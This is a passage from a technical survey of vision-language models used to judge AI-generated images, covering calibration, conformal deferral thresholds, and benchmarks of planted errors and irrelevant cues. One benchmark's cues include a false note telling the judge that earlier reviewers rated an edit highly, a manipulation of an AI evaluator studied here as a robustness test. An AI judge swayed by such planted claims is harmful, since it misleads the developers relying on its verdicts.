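Different phrasings might suit different pictures, so Slyman and colleagues let the weights depend on the kind of image. They first turn a set of pictures into CLIP vectors and sort these into K clusters of similar pictures. A new picture belongs to each cluster to some degree, written p(z | x) for cluster z, with higher values for clusters it resembles more. The weights w_za for each cluster then maximize

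Σ_j Σ_z p(z | x_j) [ Σ_a w_za ln p(y_j* | x_j, a) − Σ_a w_za ln w_za ]

The method judges a new pair by averaging the results from the phrasings with each cluster's weights, then averaging across clusters, with each cluster weighted by p(z | x). In an example with 64 clusters and 200 labels, a landscape-artist persona got the highest weight for pictures of fields and skies, and a graphic-designer persona got the highest weight for pictures of space.

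These are the results with ten phrasings and 20 labeled pairs. The last column gives the average confidence on pairs with no right answer:

| Method | Calls per pair | Accuracy | ECE | MCE | Brier score | Confidence, no right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrasing | 1 | 0.667 | 0.260 | 0.401 | 0.271 | 0.84 |
| Best phrasing on the labeled pairs | 1 | 0.812 | 0.127 | 0.317 | 0.152 | 0.83 |
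| Plain average | 10 | 0.804 | 0.142 | 0.250 | 0.151 | 0.66 |
| Bayesian weights | 10 | 0.810 | 0.114 | 0.285 | 0.147 | 0.72 |
| Clustered weights | 10 | 0.820 | 0.091 | 0.189 | 0.135 | 0.71 |

The clustered method has the best calibration, but its accuracy is less than one point above that of the best single phrasing, which needs a tenth of the calls. A developer who only wants more accurate verdicts can get most of the gain by testing ten phrasings on 20 labeled pairs. The extra calls are useful mainly when the developer also needs well-calibrated confidence, for example to decide which verdicts to check.

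#### Pairs with no right answer

For the test in the last column, Slyman and colleagues paired pictures that shared a caption. The pictures showed people in various occupations or courses of study, who differed in characteristics such as age and gender. The researchers argue that an unbiased judge has no reason to prefer either picture, so its confidence should be 50%.

GPT-4o's average confidence was 84% with a random phrasing and 83% with the best one. Selecting a good phrasing had halved expected calibration error (ECE) on the HPSv2 pairs, but it barely reduced this overconfidence. Every method of combining phrasings brought confidence much closer to 50%.

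The assumption behind the test is questionable, because two pictures of a nurse can differ in sharpness or anatomy as well as in the nurse's age. Some confident preferences may have been justified. The test also rewards caution alone, because a judge that reported 50% on every pair would pass it perfectly. The plain average did best on this test but had a higher ECE than the weighted methods on HPSv2, possibly because it was too cautious on pairs that did have a better picture.

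### How far the result holds

GPT-4o is an old judge, and the HPSv2 pictures date from 2023 or earlier. Those pictures are apparently easier to judge than current ones, since GPT-4o reached about 81% on them with a well-worded instruction but only 60% on the newer pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2. The exact gains are therefore unlikely to carry over to a 2026 judge.

It is also doubtful that the clusters produce the improvement. ECE was 0.090 or 0.091 with any number of clusters from 4 to 64, and accuracy hardly changed. If different kinds of pictures needed different phrasings, going from 4 clusters to 64 should have made some difference.

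The published formulas suggest another explanation. The Bayesian method counts the entropy term once, however many labels there are, while the clustered method puts it inside the sum over labeled pairs and so counts it once per pair. The clustered method's weights are then proportional to a typical probability rather than to a product of probabilities. In the example with 0.75 and 0.70, the better phrasing gets 52% of the weight instead of 80%, and more labels don't increase its share.

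According to this formula, the clustered method is close to a plain average that gives somewhat less weight to bad phrasings, which could explain both why it is better calibrated and why the number of clusters makes little difference. However, the researchers report that with 64 clusters and 200 labels, many clusters settled on one phrasing. The formula wouldn't produce that, so their code may differ from it. The paper doesn't test a version with one cluster and the same entropy term, which would show whether the clusters help.

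The case for averaging itself is stronger, because Weng and colleagues tested it independently on newer models. The average of 15 phrasings had a lower NLL than the best single phrasing in 13 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, and a lower ECE in 10. Most of the gain in NLL needs only a few calls, since three phrasings typically achieved 60% of the improvement and five achieved 76%.

#### Correcting the confidence directly

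With enough labels, a developer can also correct the probabilities themselves. Temperature scaling, one of the methods Weng and colleagues tried, divides the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) by a number T chosen to fit the labeled data. With T = 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%. The preferred answer stays the same, and the ranking of verdicts by confidence also stays the same for a single phrasing.

Weng and colleagues used about 8,100 labeled examples to choose a correction, once together with a single phrasing and once for the average. They then measured ECE on new examples from the same dataset and on a second dataset:

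| Method | Calls per input | ECE, same dataset | ECE, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 15 | 0.109 | 0.163 |
| Corrected single phrasing | 1 | 0.042 | 0.133 |
| Corrected average | 15 | 0.049 | 0.097 |

On the same dataset, one corrected phrasing was at least as good as 15 and took far less compute. On the second dataset, the corrected average was better. A developer who always judges the same kind of picture could use one corrected phrasing, while someone who expects new generators or new kinds of prompt has reason to use several. These results come from safety classification and may not hold for preferences between pictures.

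Changing the model's weights is another option. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) trained a VLM to give "Yes" a higher probability for the picture people preferred when asked "Is this a good image of [prompt]?" The model kept most of its visual reasoning ability but predicted preferences less well than a standard reward model.

The loss may be part of the reason. It has the same form as ImageReward's, but uses the two pictures' "Yes" probabilities in place of scores. Their difference can't exceed 1, so σ never rises above 0.73, and the loss stays well above zero even when the model ranks every pair correctly. The paper calls this method calibration, but it only trains the model to rank one picture above the other, which doesn't ensure that the model is right 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%.

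### Sending doubtful verdicts to people

With deferral, a developer accepts verdicts above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to human reviewers. Coverage is the share of verdicts accepted, and error is the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. An error-coverage curve plots error against coverage as the threshold varies.

For the judge with 50 verdicts at 90% confidence and 50 at 60%, accepting every verdict gives 100% coverage and a 35% error rate. A threshold of 80% cuts coverage to 50% but lowers the error rate only to 30%. People would have to judge the other 50 pairs, and 15 of the 50 accepted verdicts would still be wrong. If the judge had been right on 90% of its 90% verdicts, only five of them would have been wrong.

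The curve depends only on whether correct verdicts have higher confidence than wrong ones. Calibration matters when choosing a threshold, because you can tell in advance how much error it will allow only if confidence is calibrated. In Slyman and colleagues' tests, the clustered method had the lowest error at every level of coverage.

A leaderboard can also keep doubtful verdicts but give them less weight. *K-Sort Eval* has a VLM rank a new generator's pictures against those of existing generators. It then adjusts how much each ranking changes the result according to how well the VLM agrees with earlier human votes.

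#### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

It is risky to take a judge's confidence at face value. A developer who wants at most 10% errors might accept every verdict with at least 90% confidence. When Badshah and colleagues tried this on MT-Bench, the error was about twice the target. Their own method, SCOPE, sets the threshold with labeled pairs instead:

| Judge | Accepted at 90% confidence (%) | Of these, wrong (%) | Accepted by SCOPE (%) | Of these, wrong (%) |
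|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.7 | 25.1 | 24.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.3 | 23.1 | 50.4 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.3 | 20.0 | 50.2 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.9 | 18.4 | 54.3 | 9.8 |

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) also found that face-value thresholds fail. With GPT-4 as the judge and a target of 85% agreement with people, these thresholds missed the target in every run on two of four datasets.

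SCOPE averages each pair's probabilities over both orders and then looks for the loosest threshold at which the labeled pairs satisfy

(number wrong) − α × (number accepted) ≤ −1

where α is the highest error rate the developer will tolerate. With α = 0.10 and 100 accepted pairs, at most nine may be wrong. The −1 is a small safety margin, without which the threshold could fit the labeled pairs by luck and exceed the target on new ones. If no threshold passes, the judge accepts nothing.

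This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labeled examples to turn any confidence signal into a guarantee. The guarantee holds even for a poor judge, but such a judge will defer most of its verdicts. With a target of 5% errors on MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 1.8% of pairs and Llama 3.1 70B only 7.2%. The researchers used 1,000 labeled pairs to set each threshold, whereas 20 were enough to choose a phrasing.

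*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) uses a similar rule. The judge returns A, B or both, and pairs marked "both" go to a person. Like SCOPE, it deals with text. The mathematics would also work for images, but it is an open question what share of its verdicts an image judge could keep.

#### Ranges for scores

Conformal prediction can also put a range around a single score. The basic version, which *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes for judges of text, starts by measuring how far the judge's scores are from human scores on labeled examples. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the margin on either side of a score is the 90th smallest of these distances. If that distance is 1.5 points, a score of 3 becomes a range from 1.5 to 4.5. On average, such ranges will include the human score at least 90% of the time.

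Kumar and colleagues used a finer version, in which a small neural network first learns from the probabilities the judge gave to all five scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most overconfident of their three judges but got the narrowest ranges, averaging 2.85 points wide, compared with 3.05 and 3.13 for the others. Even when one score had nearly all the probability, the tiny amounts left for the other scores indicated which way the judge might be wrong, so labeled examples can recover useful information from an extremely overconfident judge.

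The ranges varied widely by subject. They were about 2 points wide on questions about image aesthetics, but 3.2 to 3.4 points wide for all three judges on questions about AI-generated pictures from DiffusionDB, on a scale that spans only 4 points. One judge, LLaVA-Critic, scored the DiffusionDB answers 1.2 points too high on average, and its scores were almost unrelated to the human ones. The human ratings may account for part of this, since the set has only 299 examples with one rating each. Even so, a developer has little reason to accept a score without a human check when its range covers most of the scale.

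#### When the pictures change

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the labeled ones. A threshold set on pictures from one generator is not guaranteed to work for another, whose mistakes may look different. Weng and colleagues chose thresholds on one dataset that would wrongly flag at most 5% of safe inputs. On a second dataset, the average rate of wrong flags exceeded 5% for every method they tried, including those with corrected probabilities.

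## Detecting real errors in an image

A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and under every wording, and still overlook a cup on the wrong side. Error sensitivity measures whether its verdict worsens when someone puts a real error into an image:

E = (1/N) Σ 1[ sᵢ′ < sᵢ ]

Here sᵢ is the score of correct image i, sᵢ′ is the score of a copy with an error, and N is the number of images. The bracket is 1 if the copy scores lower and 0 otherwise. In pairwise comparison, the bracket is 1 if the judge picks the correct image.

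To test whether a judge detects errors, researchers change one thing in an image and leave the rest alone. Measuring agreement with people can't replace this test, because two ordinary images differ in many ways, and a judge that scores only beauty will agree with people whenever the correct image is also the prettier one. In *ImagenWorld*, the VLM's ratings of how well images fitted their prompts had a 0.70 correlation with human ratings, yet the same VLM penalized visual defects too little.

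### How FOCUS plants errors

Khan and colleagues built their benchmark, FOCUS, in this way. For its text-to-image part, they took 750 prompts from seven existing benchmarks and had Gemini 3 Pro Image make a good picture for each. They then gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the prompt and the picture and had it write an instruction for adding an error, which Gemini 3 Pro Image carried out.

Annotators compared each edited copy with its original. They kept an edit as an error if it was subtle but clearly deserved a lower score, and rejected edits that had failed or looked absurd. If an edit didn't contradict the prompt, they labeled it harmless. This left 1,844 copies with an error and 519 with a harmless change. The errors fall into four groups:

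- Visual fidelity covers objects, their attributes and their positions. One prompt asks for a silver knife strictly to the right of a basket, and the edit moves it to the left.
- Scene coherence covers style, setting and completeness. In one copy, a modern digital multimeter lies on a workbench in a Victorian laboratory.
- Physical plausibility covers physical laws, causes and effects. A heavy bowling ball rests on a trampoline, but the fabric stays flat.
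- Text rendering covers words and symbols. The word "Breathe" on a foggy window becomes "Braethe".

The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, all at their highest reasoning setting. The plain instruction was to give an overall score or choice. A second version named criteria, such as adherence to the prompt and image quality, and required a separate verdict on each. The researchers also tried adding a rubric defining each score or, for comparisons, a list of rules. They ran every comparison in both orders.

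### How many errors the judges missed

These are the shares of errors missed, in percent:

| Format | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, plain | 46.2 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 54.8 |
| Pointwise, rubric only | 46.2 | 52.3 | 56.3 | 54.2 |
| Pointwise, named criteria | 33.0 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 46.5 |
| Pointwise, criteria and rubric | 32.1 | 34.3 | 37.9 | 47.7 |
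| Pairwise, plain | 31.5 | 31.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| Pairwise, named criteria | 17.7 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 25.9 |
| Pairwise, criteria and rules | 18.0 | 24.8 | 24.7 | 25.2 |
| Reference-guided | 21.7 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 27.8 |

With a plain instruction, three of the four judges gave more than half of the faulty copies the same score as the original. Naming the criteria helped with both scoring and comparison, while a rubric alone made almost no difference. Judges caught more errors when comparing images than when scoring them, which is consistent with GenArena, where comparison agreed more with people. Even the best combination, Gemini comparing images on named criteria, missed more than one error in six.

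The rows don't all define a miss in the same way. In pointwise scoring, the judge misses an error if its score stays the same, so even a higher score counts as a detection. In pairwise comparison, the judge misses an error unless it picks the original alone, so a tie counts as a miss. In reference-guided scoring, the judge misses an error if it gives the faulty copy a perfect score.

Named criteria also give a pointwise judge more chances to detect an error, because a change in any relevant score counts as detection. If four scores each had an independent 15% chance of changing at random, at least one would change in 48% of cases. Part of the improvement from naming criteria may therefore be random variation.

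#### The hardest errors

Physical plausibility was the hardest group in both pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison, and scene coherence was the easiest. Khan and colleagues suggest that physical errors require deeper reasoning about physics or common sense, but most of their published examples don't require it. For example, the bowling ball prompt describes the ball making the fabric stretch deeply downwards, so a judge could catch the error by comparing the image with the prompt.

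*Semantic Visual Anomaly Detection and Reasoning in AI-Generated Images* (2025) also found that ordinary VLMs struggle with violations of physics, common sense and normal relations between objects. *PhyDetEx* (2025) offers one explanation. In its tests on videos of impossible events, VLMs tended to overlook the impossibility when they assumed that a video was real, but found it when told that a model had generated the video.

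That explanation doesn't account for the misses in FOCUS, since its instructions already tell the judge that an AI model made the picture. The warning may also work partly by making a VLM more likely to flag any video, including videos that show possible events.

#### More reasoning and unused explanations

More reasoning didn't reliably help. When judges scored images with criteria and a rubric, they did best at the medium reasoning setting and had many more misses at the high setting. When they compared images with criteria and rules, more reasoning generally made them worse. All the figures in the table come from the highest setting, so they may understate what these models can do. It's unclear why more reasoning hurt, but it could lead judges to drop correct objections along with mistaken ones.

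A judge may fail to perceive an error, or it may perceive the error but not penalize it, a distinction that *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) draws for judges of written answers. A judge that sees that a cup is on the wrong side but still gives the image a high score needs a different remedy from one that doesn't notice the mistake.

To separate the two, Khan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the Gemini judge's explanations for any mention of a mistake. Counting these mentions as detections improved the results only slightly, though more in pointwise scoring than in comparison. Most of the errors that the scores missed were therefore missing from the explanations too. The true gain may be even smaller, because an explanation could mention some other flaw instead of the planted one.

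### Harmless edits and false alarms

A judge that lowered its score after every edit would catch every error and be useless. The harmless edits in FOCUS test for this. A false alarm is a changed verdict after a harmless edit, and a hit is a changed verdict after a real error. These are the hit and false alarm rates in percent, calculated from the study's results:

| Judge | Plain pointwise, hits | False alarms | Criteria and rubric, hits | False alarms | Reference-guided, hits | False alarms |
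|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.8 | 45.3 | 67.9 | 60.4 | 78.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.4 | 37.3 | 65.7 | 57.5 | 70.0 | 64.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.9 | 36.0 | 62.1 | 56.7 | 72.1 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 45.2 | 31.7 | 52.3 | 43.1 | 72.2 | 67.0 |

The judges' scores changed almost as often after a harmless edit as after a real error. Across all the pointwise instructions, the gap between the two rates was only 5 to 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about five points, so a changed score is weak evidence that a judge noticed the error. Some of the changes may be random, and scoring the same original image twice would show how many.

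#### A better judge or a stricter one

Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell errors from harmless changes from its general readiness to object. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, applies it to language models that answer factual questions. The ability to discriminate is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve (0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%). A judge with a d′ of 0 objects to harmless edits as often as to errors. A judge that becomes stricter raises both rates and can keep the same d′.

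Giving the pointwise judges criteria and a rubric made their scores change more often, but there is no sign that it helped them recognize errors. Gemini's hit rate rose by 14 points, but its false alarm rate rose by 15, and its d′ went from 0.21 to 0.20. Qwen3.5's d′ fell from 0.36 to 0.23, and d′ also fell for the other two judges. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) interprets the same joint rise in hits and false alarms in language models as a sign of response bias.

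Giving the judges a reference image worked little better. They gave less than a perfect score to about two thirds of the harmless copies and 70% to 78% of the faulty ones. They apparently treated many differences from the reference as faults, even in details the prompt didn't specify.

When Khan and colleagues replaced the reference with a different correct picture, Gemini's share of missed errors fell from 21.7% to 16.5% and Qwen3.5's from 27.8% to 17.3%. They conclude that varied references help. But a judge has more reasons to withhold a perfect score when a picture looks less like the reference, whether or not the picture contains an error. Only the false alarm rate with the new references could show which explanation is right.

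#### False alarms in comparisons

The pairwise judges treated a harmless copy and its original as equal in only 11% to 19% of cases with named criteria, compared with 20% to 35% with the plain instruction. So judges using the format that caught the most errors also most often preferred one image when neither deserved a penalty. Khan and colleagues suggest that judges asked to choose tend to prefer one image even when they should call a tie.

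These figures don't show that comparison is as bad as scoring at telling faulty pairs from harmless ones, because the judge can prefer either image in a pair. Gemini, using named criteria, picked the correct original over the faulty copy in 82% of pairs and named a winner in 86% of the harmless pairs. We can't tell from the published share of ties how often that winner was the original. If it was the original half the time, Gemini favored the original in 43% of harmless pairs and 82% of faulty ones, which gives a d′ of 1.1. If it was nearly always the original, Gemini favored the original about equally often in both kinds of pair and showed no ability to recognize errors.

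How much false alarms matter depends on how the judge is used. When it ranks generators, arbitrary choices between equally good images mostly cancel out. When it screens images before a customer sees them, each false alarm discards a good image. When it is used to train a generator, a false alarm penalizes the generator for something harmless, and repeating the same false alarm consistently would teach the generator to avoid that harmless feature.

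### Whether the test favors Gemini

Gemini models created the original images, devised the errors and made the edits, and a Gemini model then missed the fewest errors. Favoring its own work can't explain Gemini's lead in the comparisons, because the same Gemini generator made both pictures in each pair. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) did find this bias in image captioning, where multimodal models gave their own captions higher scores and Gemini 2.5 Pro was among those with a relatively strong bias.

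Only the faulty picture had gone through an extra edit, which may leave slight traces in texture or sharpness. A judge that penalizes such traces would choose the original even if it didn't detect the error.

Gemini may be able to detect real errors in images. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini assessed real images and versions with synthetic changes to the environment. Gemini accepted 99.4% of the real images but only 43.8% of the altered ones, the lowest rate of the three. The study found no sign that judges favored their own company's models.

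In FOCUS, too, Gemini changed its pointwise score after harmless edits more often than most of the other judges. With the plain instruction, it had the most hits but also the most false alarms, and its d′ was the lowest of the four, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Its lead in pointwise scoring is therefore not evidence that it recognizes errors better. Its lead in comparisons may be real, but to show this we would need to know which image it chose in the harmless pairs.

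The errors may also be easier for Gemini to detect, since Gemini 3.1 Pro could plant only errors that it could describe. But it also wrote a reason why each error would be easy to miss, so it may have chosen errors that it tends to miss too.

Planted errors could also differ from those generators make by accident. *VIABLE* (2026), which plants errors to test judges of AI assistance for visually impaired people, warns that natural failures may be subtler and more entangled. In FOCUS, an otherwise good picture contains a single error, while a generator that misplaces the cup may also distort its handle. A second flaw gives the judge another chance to lower the picture's score, so natural failures could be easier to penalize even if each flaw is harder to identify.

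### Errors that generators make on their own

In *SalArt-VQA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the same four models on natural errors. They generated about 13,000 images with Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2 [klein], using prompts that never asked for mistakes, and searched them for obvious defects such as extra fingers or impossible reflections. Imagen 4, also a Google model, produced the fewest. The researchers kept 356 images with defects, including 30 from an earlier collection, and matched each with a similar real photograph.

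They made another 119 faulty images by having a FLUX model redraw one body part, such as a hand, in a generated picture until an error appeared. They also kept the original version of each picture.

The models first answered whether an image contained at least one salient defect, meaning an obvious abnormality. Three separate questions asked them to name the affected region, to choose the box around it and to pick the right description of the defect. These are the results in percent, with a smaller Gemini model added:

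| Model | Faulty images flagged | Real photographs flagged | Faulty images with all four answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4 | 49.7 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4 | 6.7 | 32.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6 | 0.0 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 33.3 | 3.4 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| People | 100.0 | 0.5 | 100.0 |

People's results are near-perfect partly because the benchmark contains only items on which three reviewers agreed. Even so, people see these defects easily, and GPT-5.4 missed 95% of them.

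The trade-off between misses and false alarms is even clearer here than in FOCUS. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught almost every defect but flagged half of the real photographs. Flash Lite missed one defect in six but raised few false alarms. Both have a d′ of about 2.5, so by this measure they are equally good at telling faulty images from photographs, and Pro flags images more readily. Pro's d′ is a rough estimate because it missed only three images.

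These values are far above the 0.2 to 0.4 that plain pointwise scoring reaches in FOCUS. The gap is unsurprising because judges in FOCUS must tell subtle errors from harmless edits, which is harder than telling obvious defects from real photographs, as they do in this test.

GPT-5.4's result partly reflects a tendency to answer "no". The instruction tells models to ignore minor or debatable flaws, and GPT-5.4 did much better on some of the questions about where a defect was than on whether there was one. The smaller Qwen3.5-35B has the same tendency. It flagged only 21% of the faulty images but chose the right description from five options for 52%, when guessing would give 20%. In FOCUS, GPT-5.4 missed only slightly more errors than Gemini when scoring with criteria and a rubric. A model's apparent ability to detect errors can therefore depend heavily on the threshold the question sets for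 what counts as an error.

Developers sometimes deliberately set a very low threshold for failing an image. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) has GPT-5.4 inspect pictures for structural defects and tells it to fail an image whenever it is in doubt. This is a sensible precaution for a model that flags so few defects by default, but only a test on images without defects can show how many the stricter judge wrongly rejects.

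#### What the threshold does to a measured error rate

Suppose 200 of 1,000 generated images have an obvious defect, and the models perform as they did in the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro would flag 199 of the faulty images and about 398 of the good ones, so only a third of the images it flagged would be faulty. Flash Lite would flag 167 faulty images and 54 good ones. GPT-5.4 would flag nine images, all faulty.

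Of the images, 80% were free of defects, but Gemini 3.1 Pro rated only 40% as defect-free and GPT-5.4 rated 99% as defect-free. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how accepting bad outputs inflates measured quality most when true quality is low, and rejecting good outputs deflates it most when true quality is high.

The false alarm rates in this example may be too low because they come from real photographs. The models were told to treat real photographs as free of defects, so a model could answer "no" just by recognizing a photograph. The generated pictures from before the redrawing are a harder test. On the questions about where the defect was and what it looked like, the correct answer for these pictures was always "none of these". Claude Opus 4.6 gave that answer on all three questions for 96.3% of real photographs but only 0.8% of the generated pictures,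 compared with 99.2% for people.

These questions may exaggerate the problem, since asking for the most salient defect suggests that there is one. But the same wording did not lead Claude to name defects in the real photographs. It seems much more likely to name a defect when a picture looks generated, and a judge of image generators sees only generated pictures.

#### Right answers for the wrong reason

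Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 99.4% of the faulty images but answered all four questions correctly on only 53.3%. It picked the wrong description of the error on 18.9% of the images, and the right description but the wrong place on another 27.2%. In one example, a man holding a banana has an extra finger on his left hand, but several models flagged his right hand or the banana instead.

A correct verdict may be enough for a leaderboard, even if the judge's explanation is wrong. But an editing system that used the wrong explanation to repair the image would redraw a normal hand and leave the one with an extra finger. A judge that objects to the wrong feature may also miss the real defect in images where that feature is absent.

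#### Two sources of defects

The study also found that detection rates varied with how a defect arose. Flash Lite flagged 78.9% of the defects that came directly from a generator and 96.6% of those that came from redrawing. Claude Opus 4.6 also did better on the redrawn images (56.3% against 44.7%), whereas Qwen3.5 did worse (25.2% against 36.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well on both. None of these defects was deliberate, so this isn't a direct test of planted errors, but it suggests that a ranking of judges based on edited images, such as the one in FOCUS, may not hold for errors that generators make in one pass.

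### When the wrong image looks more familiar

The images compared in FOCUS are nearly equal apart from the error. In practice, the wrong image may be more appealing in some other way, so a judge has to give the error enough weight. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) compares correct images with incorrect ones that show more familiar subjects. One prompt asks for an animal by a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong.

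The researchers made pairs of one correct and one incorrect picture for animals, objects and people. Two automatic measures of image quality gave the correct and incorrect pictures nearly the same average score, so differences in quality are unlikely to explain the results. On a sample of 900 pairs, the majority of human annotators chose the correct picture in 91% of the animal pairs, 86% of the pairs with people and 82% of the object pairs. GPT-5 scored each picture separately and gave the correct one a higher score in only 56%, 51% and 54% of pairs, respectively.

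GPT-5 may be less biased than this suggests, because equal scores counted as failures. A judge that never scored the cat higher but often gave both pictures the same score could get the same result. The evidence of bias is stronger for older measures. CLIPScore gave the correct picture the higher score in 25% to 32% of pairs, and PickScore in 31% to 34%. Their scores are fine-grained enough that ties should be rare, so they must usually have scored the familiar but wrong picture higher.

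Training on such pairs raised accuracy to between 91% and 98%. However, the correct picture was always the less typical one in both training and the test, so a model could succeed by preferring unusual subjects, without counting branches. Roy and colleagues present their model only as a first attempt at a remedy, not as a general replacement for other judges.

Errors that VLMs overlook also become more common when a VLM selects the images. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a VLM with eight billion parameters picked one of 16 images for each prompt. A VLM judge then passed many of the incorrect picks, which hid much of the difference people saw between the selected images and those from a generator trained with reinforcement learning. A second judge from another model family made the same mistake, but less often. A judge built on an object detector doesn't share the VLMs' weaknesses,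 but it was unreliable on prompts that specified colors.

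## Reacting to changes that should not matter

A judge is invariant if its score stays the same under any change that leaves quality the same:

J(T(x)) = J(x) whenever Q(T(x)) = Q(x)

Here J(x) is the judge's score for picture x, Q(x) is the picture's true quality, and T is a change to the picture or to the way the judge receives it.

Invariance is hard to test because an edit that seems harmless can affect the quality of the picture. Mirroring a picture does no harm if the prompt asks for "a red cup and two green books", but it makes a correct picture wrong if the prompt puts the cup on the left. Brightening the picture might wash out the red of the cup. A changed score is therefore evidence of bias only if someone has shown that the edit did not affect quality.

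### The design of EditJudgeBias

Huang and colleagues took this condition seriously in their benchmark, EditJudgeBias, which also supplied the order reversal results. It contains 1,196 edits from five published benchmarks. Because some of these benchmarks share material, they amount to three independent collections. The same five judges rated each edit from 1 to 10 on how well it followed the instruction, on editing quality and on how well it preserved other details. They then rated it again with one of 13 cues added. The cues enter at four points:

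- Protocol: the two edits in a pair swap places.
- Prompt: the judge reads a false note that earlier reviewers rated the edit very highly, or the name of the model that made it.
- Pixels: the picture gets 20% more saturation, 20% more brightness, a warm filter, a black border, a faint "Reference Image" watermark, or a word from the instruction printed along the top.
- Edited content: the picture gets a red box around the edited region, a magnified inset of that region, a caption repeating the instruction, or an unrelated sticker. The sticker covers at most 4% of the picture and sits outside the edited region.

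#### Checking that the edits survived

Three VLMs compared edits with and without each cue, using 110 images per cue. To test whether these models could notice real damage, the researchers also blurred some edited regions and partly or fully undid others by blending them back towards the source picture. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught about half of the edits that were 25% undone and at least 88% of those that were completely undone. GPT-4o mini caught most of the blurring but only about 3% of the completely undone edits, so its approval is weak evidence that an edit still follows the instruction. Evidence from the models on this point comes mainly from Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is also one of the judges being tested.

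People checked 30 examples of each cue that alters the image. Part of this check included unchanged copies for comparison, and in that part no cue had significantly more clear failures than the copies. However, annotators saw at least a slight change to the edit in 11 of the 30 examples with the magnified inset, so Huang and colleagues report that cue separately. With only 30 examples per cue, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10% even if none of them fails.

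A more serious limitation is that the annotators were told to ignore borders, brightness and stickers and to judge only whether the requested edit had changed. Their checks therefore support the claim that a sticker leaves the edit intact, but not the claim that the picture looks as good with the sticker. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that lower ratings for quality or preserved detail could be legitimate. For cues that alter the image, the rating for following the instruction is therefore the fairest test.

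### Two baselines for noise

The main measure is the average size of the change in a rating:

I = (1/n) Σ |J(xᵢ with cue) − J(xᵢ without cue)|

Taking the absolute value stops rises and falls from canceling out, but it also makes random variation look like an effect. A judge whose rating randomly moves up or down by one point each time has an I of 1, even if it has no bias.

Huang and colleagues measured this noise in two ways. For the first baseline, they saved each edited picture again as a high-quality JPEG, which makes no visible difference, and had the judge rate the copy. For the second, they repeated the same query on 200 edits. A cue counts as having an effect only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above both baselines. Using only one baseline could make noise look like an effect, because GPT-5.5 varied more on repeated queries while the other four judges varied more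 on the copies.

These are the average changes, in points, in the rating for following the instruction:

| Cue | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 | VIEScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of high ratings | 0.82 | 1.85 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Name of the editing model | 0.64 | 1.78 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| More saturation | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Printed word | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
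| Red box | 0.94 | 1.49 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| Sticker | 1.08 | 1.48 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| Baseline: unchanged copy | 0.62 | 1.75 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Baseline: repeated query | 0.92 | 1.37 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Nearly all of the apparent effect of model names on Gemini's ratings could be noise. Telling Gemini which model made an edit changed its rating by 1.78 points on average, six times as much as for Kimi, but saving the file again, as a baseline, changed Gemini's rating by 1.75 points.

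The same problem affects the study's ranking of judges. Gemini ranks last on invariance, with an average change of 1.29 points across all cues and ratings, but that is less than its average change on either baseline. The ranking shows that Gemini's ratings vary a lot, not that irrelevant cues influence Gemini more than they influence other judges.

Extra saturation changed Gemini's rating less than half as much as an unchanged copy did, but a visible change should not produce less variation than no change. The two sets of queries probably differed in some other way, such as when they ran or which version of the model was used. Gemini's baseline may therefore be too high for some cues and hide real effects.

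Averaging the signed changes helps with this because random rises and falls cancel out. The false claim raised Gemini's rating by 0.44 points on average, even though the size of the changes was barely above the baseline.

### Which cues moved the ratings

These are the signed average changes in the rating for following the instruction:

| Cue | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 | VIEScore |
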